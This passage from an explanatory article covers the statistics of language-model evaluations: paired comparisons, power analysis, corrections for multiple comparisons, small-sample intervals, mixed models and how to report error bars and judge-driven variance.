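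Grouping among items doesn't affect the standard error of a score on those exact items, as long as the trials are independent, because the groups are fixed along with the items.

### Comparing two models on the same items

If two models each score about 60% on 100 items, with one trial per item, each score has a standard error of 4.9 points. If the scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(4.9² + 4.9²), or 6.9 points.

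Scores on the same items are rarely independent, because an item that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. An unlucky selection of items lowers both scores and affects the difference much less. If r is the correlation between the models' item scores, then:

standard error of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

With a correlation of 0.5, this gives 4.9 points instead of 6.9. Getting the same improvement by adding items would take twice as many.

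A *paired comparison* calculates the difference on each item, then the mean and standard error of those differences. Suppose Model A solves 65 items and Model B solves 55:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 48 | 17 |
| A fails | 7 | 28 |

If the evaluator ignores the pairing, the 10-point gap has a 95% interval from −3.5 to 23.5 points, which leaves open whether A is better. With pairing, the interval runs from 0.6 to 19.4 points. The models agree on 76 items, so the gap comes entirely from the other 24.

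Wang compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that, with one trial per item, the standard error of the paired difference is generally about the same as that of one model's score. When the two models have similar scores, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between their scores on individual items.

Pairing also makes repeated trials more valuable. Consider two models that both have a 90% chance on the same 50 items and a 30% chance on the other 50. Pairing removes all the between-item variance from the difference, and only the luck of individual trials remains, which averaging can reduce. The standard errors of the difference are:

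| | One trial per item | Five trials per item |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6.9 points | 4.9 points |
| Paired | 5.5 points | 2.4 points |

Real models don't have identical strengths, so some between-item variance remains after pairing. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems, a gap between two typical models has to be about 11 points to be statistically significant without pairing or averaging, 8 points with either one, and 2 to 4 points with both.

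The studies appear to disagree because they measured different things. Zhou and colleagues measured how well each model would do on new problems, and found that repeating runs helped little. Wang compared models on the same items, where differences in difficulty mostly cancel, and found that repetition helped a lot.

A paired comparison requires both models' scores on each item, which is another reason to publish item-level scores. If errors removed different items for each model, the evaluator has to compare the models only on the items that both completed.

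### How large a gap the test can detect

Before a run, evaluators can use *power analysis* to calculate how many items or trials they need to detect a gap of a given size. They usually aim for a 5% chance of declaring a difference when the models are equal and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The 5% target sets the threshold for declaring a difference at 1.96 standard errors. For 80% of results to exceed that threshold, the real gap must be at least 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.80 in total.

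The same rule gives the number of runs per model. If one run has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two averages of R runs has a variance of 2σ² / R. The squared gap must be at least 2.80², or 7.85, times this variance, so:

runs per model = 2 × 7.85 × σ² / gap²

With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, typical of the coding runs described earlier, detecting a 2-point gap takes 2 × 7.85 × 2.25 / 4 = 8.8, or 9 runs per model. Halving the gap to 1 point quadruples the requirement to 36. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated the number of runs for the lowest, median and highest standard deviations they measured:

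| Gap to detect | Standard deviation 0.7 | Standard deviation 1.5 | Standard deviation 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

This calculation treats the items as fixed. Nine runs can show that a new scaffold does better on these 500 coding items, but not necessarily that it would do better on 500 others. Suppose the difference between the two scaffolds' success probabilities has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across items. Even with unlimited runs, an estimate of the mean difference on similar items would have a standard error of 20 / √500, or 0.9 points. The evaluator could reliably detect only a gap of at least 2.80 times that, or 2.5 points, and would often miss a real 2-point improvement.

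Miller's formula for similar items includes both kinds of variance:

items needed = 7.85 × (variance of the difference in success probability + within-item variance of A / K + within-item variance of B / K) / gap²

Miller illustrates this with two fictional models whose success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5. Ignoring random variation in individual trials, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point gap requires 969 items and suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. However, these assumptions give a variance of 1/12 for the difference, not the 1/9 Miller used, so the correct number is 727 items.

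However, the suggested 1,000 items would be far too few if each model attempted each item only once. Each model's within-item variance would then be 1/6, so the formula would require 3,634 items. With ten trials per item, it would require 1,018.

A test that is too small can make two models look equal when they aren't, which matters for the "similarly safe or safer" exemption in the EU's Code of Practice. If a new model and its reference model both solve 60 of 100 items and the difference has a standard error of 4.9 points, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +10 points. The new model could therefore be considerably more dangerous. To support the claim that it is similarly safe or safer, the whole interval should lie below the largest increase that would count as negligible.

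Comparing many models creates the opposite risk, finding a difference where none exists. Four models make six pairs, and if each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is well above 5%. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) found a 19% chance in simulations. A *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, reduced it to about 4%.

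Mandujano Reyes also compared six small models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correcting for the number of comparisons, and three did afterwards. One of those three was not significant under another reasonable method, with a p-value of 0.0034 against a threshold of 0.0033. Presenting such a result as a clear win or a clear tie would be a mistake. Zhou and colleagues ranked their 16 models and found that 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs were too close to separate, even before this kind of correction.

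### Small tests and perfect scores

The intervals so far assume that the average score follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using this approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

If a model solves all 20 items in a small test, the usual formula gives a standard error of √(1 × 0 / 20) = 0 and a confidence interval from 100% to 100%, even though 20 successes can't establish that the model never fails. If it solves 19 items, the interval runs from 85% to 105%, which includes impossible success rates.

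Bowyer and colleagues recommend a *Bayesian interval*. The evaluator starts with a *prior*, which describes how plausible each success rate is before the test, and updates it with the results. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. After s successes and f failures, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + s, 1 + f), and the interval covers its middle 95%. For 20 successes in 20 items, the interval runs from about 84% to 100%.

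The *Wilson interval*, which needs no prior, also runs from about 84% to 100%. For 19 successes, it runs from 76% to 99%. Standard statistical software can calculate both intervals in a line or two of code.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with known success rates to check how often each method's 95% interval contains the true rate. With 100 items, the usual intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, while the Bayesian and Wilson intervals were close to 95%. These figures are averages over success rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so they include many extreme rates, for which the bell-curve approximation behind the usual interval is least accurate. The choice of interval hardly matters for a model that solves 60 of 100 items, since the usual interval is 50% to 70% and the Wilson interval is 50% to 69%.

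The usual interval can also be unreliable for paired comparisons when the models disagree on only a few items. In the table of 100 items above, A won 17 of the 24 items on which the models disagreed, and the usual interval just excluded zero. But an exact calculation that treats those 24 items as tosses of a fair coin gives a split at least this uneven about 6% of the time, so the gap is not quite significant at the conventional 5% level.

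Some statisticians object that Bayesian results depend on the choice of prior. With 20 items, a prior that strongly favoured high success rates would change the interval. Bowyer and colleagues used the uniform prior for this reason and tested it on models that were mostly very good or mostly very bad. It generally did no worse than the usual method and often did better. Miller's approach and theirs give nearly the same answers on tests with thousands of independent items, so the disagreement mainly concerns small, specialised tests.

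The simple Bayesian and Wilson intervals also require independent items. An evaluator who runs several trials per item, or whose items fall into related groups, needs a version that accounts for the grouping. Bowyer and colleagues provide one for groups of related items.

### NIST's statistical models

Keller and colleagues propose *generalized linear mixed models*, which other sciences already use widely. In a typical version, every language model has an ability, every item has a difficulty, and the chance of success depends on the gap between them:

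log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

A language model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of solving an item with a difficulty of 0 and a 27% chance of solving one with a difficulty of 2. The statistical model treats the difficulties as *random effects*, meaning a sample from a wider distribution, usually a bell curve. The evaluator fits the results of all the language models together, so each one's results help estimate the item difficulties.

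NIST tested 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, mixed models and simple averages gave similar estimates of accuracy on items like those in the benchmarks, but the mixed models gave narrower intervals. Some pairs of language models differed significantly on the exact benchmark items but not on similar ones.

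Mixed models can also show where the variance comes from. The language models averaged about 83% on two sets of BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading tables and one about judging logical arguments. Results varied more from question to question on the table tasks and more between attempts at the same question on the logic tasks. By the variance formula above, new questions would help more with the table tasks and repeated trials more with the logic tasks.

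The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. The simple version above assumes that an item's difficulty is the same for every language model, apart from chance. If one model is good at chemistry and weak at physics, and the reverse is true of another, no single list of difficulties fits both. NIST notes that evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data.

A badly specified statistical model can reduce precision. In the MMLU-Pro comparison, Mandujano Reyes first included an effect for each subject but none for each question. This version did not account for all six language models answering the same questions, and the standard error of a difference between two of them was 1.57 percentage points. Adding the question effect reduced it to 1.30.

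Miller's paired and clustered formulas are easier to explain than mixed models and require fewer assumptions, so they are a good default for comparing two models. Mixed models are more useful when an evaluator tests many models, has uneven numbers of trials, or wants to know which items are hard.

### How to report a result

Many published error bars are hard to interpret because they are unlabelled. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, points out that AI companies often draw them one standard error on either side of the score. Such a bar has only about a 68% chance of covering the true value, but many readers assume it almost certainly does. Arawjo recommends labelled 95% confidence intervals instead.

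Readers also can't reliably judge a difference by checking whether the error bars overlap. If two independent scores have equal standard errors and their one-standard-error bars just touch, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 16% of the time. If their 95% intervals just touch, the probability is about 0.6%, so these intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is significant. Readers can judge the difference directly by checking whether the interval for the paired difference excludes zero.

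For the example with 100 items and five trials each, a complete report could be this short:

> The model solved 60.0% of 100 independent items, averaged over five trials per item (95% confidence interval for similar items: 53.2% to 66.8%), under the configuration in the published log.

If the items come in groups, the sentence reporting the result should give the number of groups and a clustered interval. For a comparison between models, the evaluator should also report the paired difference with its own interval and the number of models compared.

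### What error bars leave out

An ordinary error bar covers the variation from the choice of items and from randomness in each trial, but not how the score would change with a different prompt, scaffold, judge or memory limit. It also can't correct a bias, such as the inflation from choosing the best of ten prompts or rerunning only the failures.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows that adding items can make this problem worse. Suppose that switching to another judge typically moves the whole score by 3 points. If the standard error from items and trials is 3.5 points, the combined standard error is √(3.5² + 3²), or 4.6 points. With 10,000 items, the standard error from items and trials shrinks to 0.35 points, but the combined one is still 3.0. A published error bar that reflects only items and trials would then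 be less than an eighth of the right width for anyone who might use another judge.

The size of the effect depends on the test. In a safety evaluation with 141 items and three LLM judges, Messing attributes 44% of the uncertainty in the average score to the choice of judge and less than 0.5% to the wording of the prompt. In that evaluation and in an application to political texts, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. On MMLU, which needs no judge, accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts, and about 80% of the uncertainty came from differences between questions.

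Whether an error bar should include these effects depends on the claim. A company that will always use one prompt and one scaffold needs the score for that configuration, and an interval that allowed for other configurations would be too wide. Someone who wants to know whether a model is good at repairing software in general needs to know how much the score changes under other reasonable setups.

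An evaluator can run a small pilot with several prompts and judges to find out what varies most, then spend the remaining budget on that. In Messing's safety evaluation, using three prompts and three judges would cut the standard error by about half at nine times the cost. When there are only two or three configurations, such as two scaffolds, reporting a separate score and interval for each is more informative, because an average would hide which one the model works better in.
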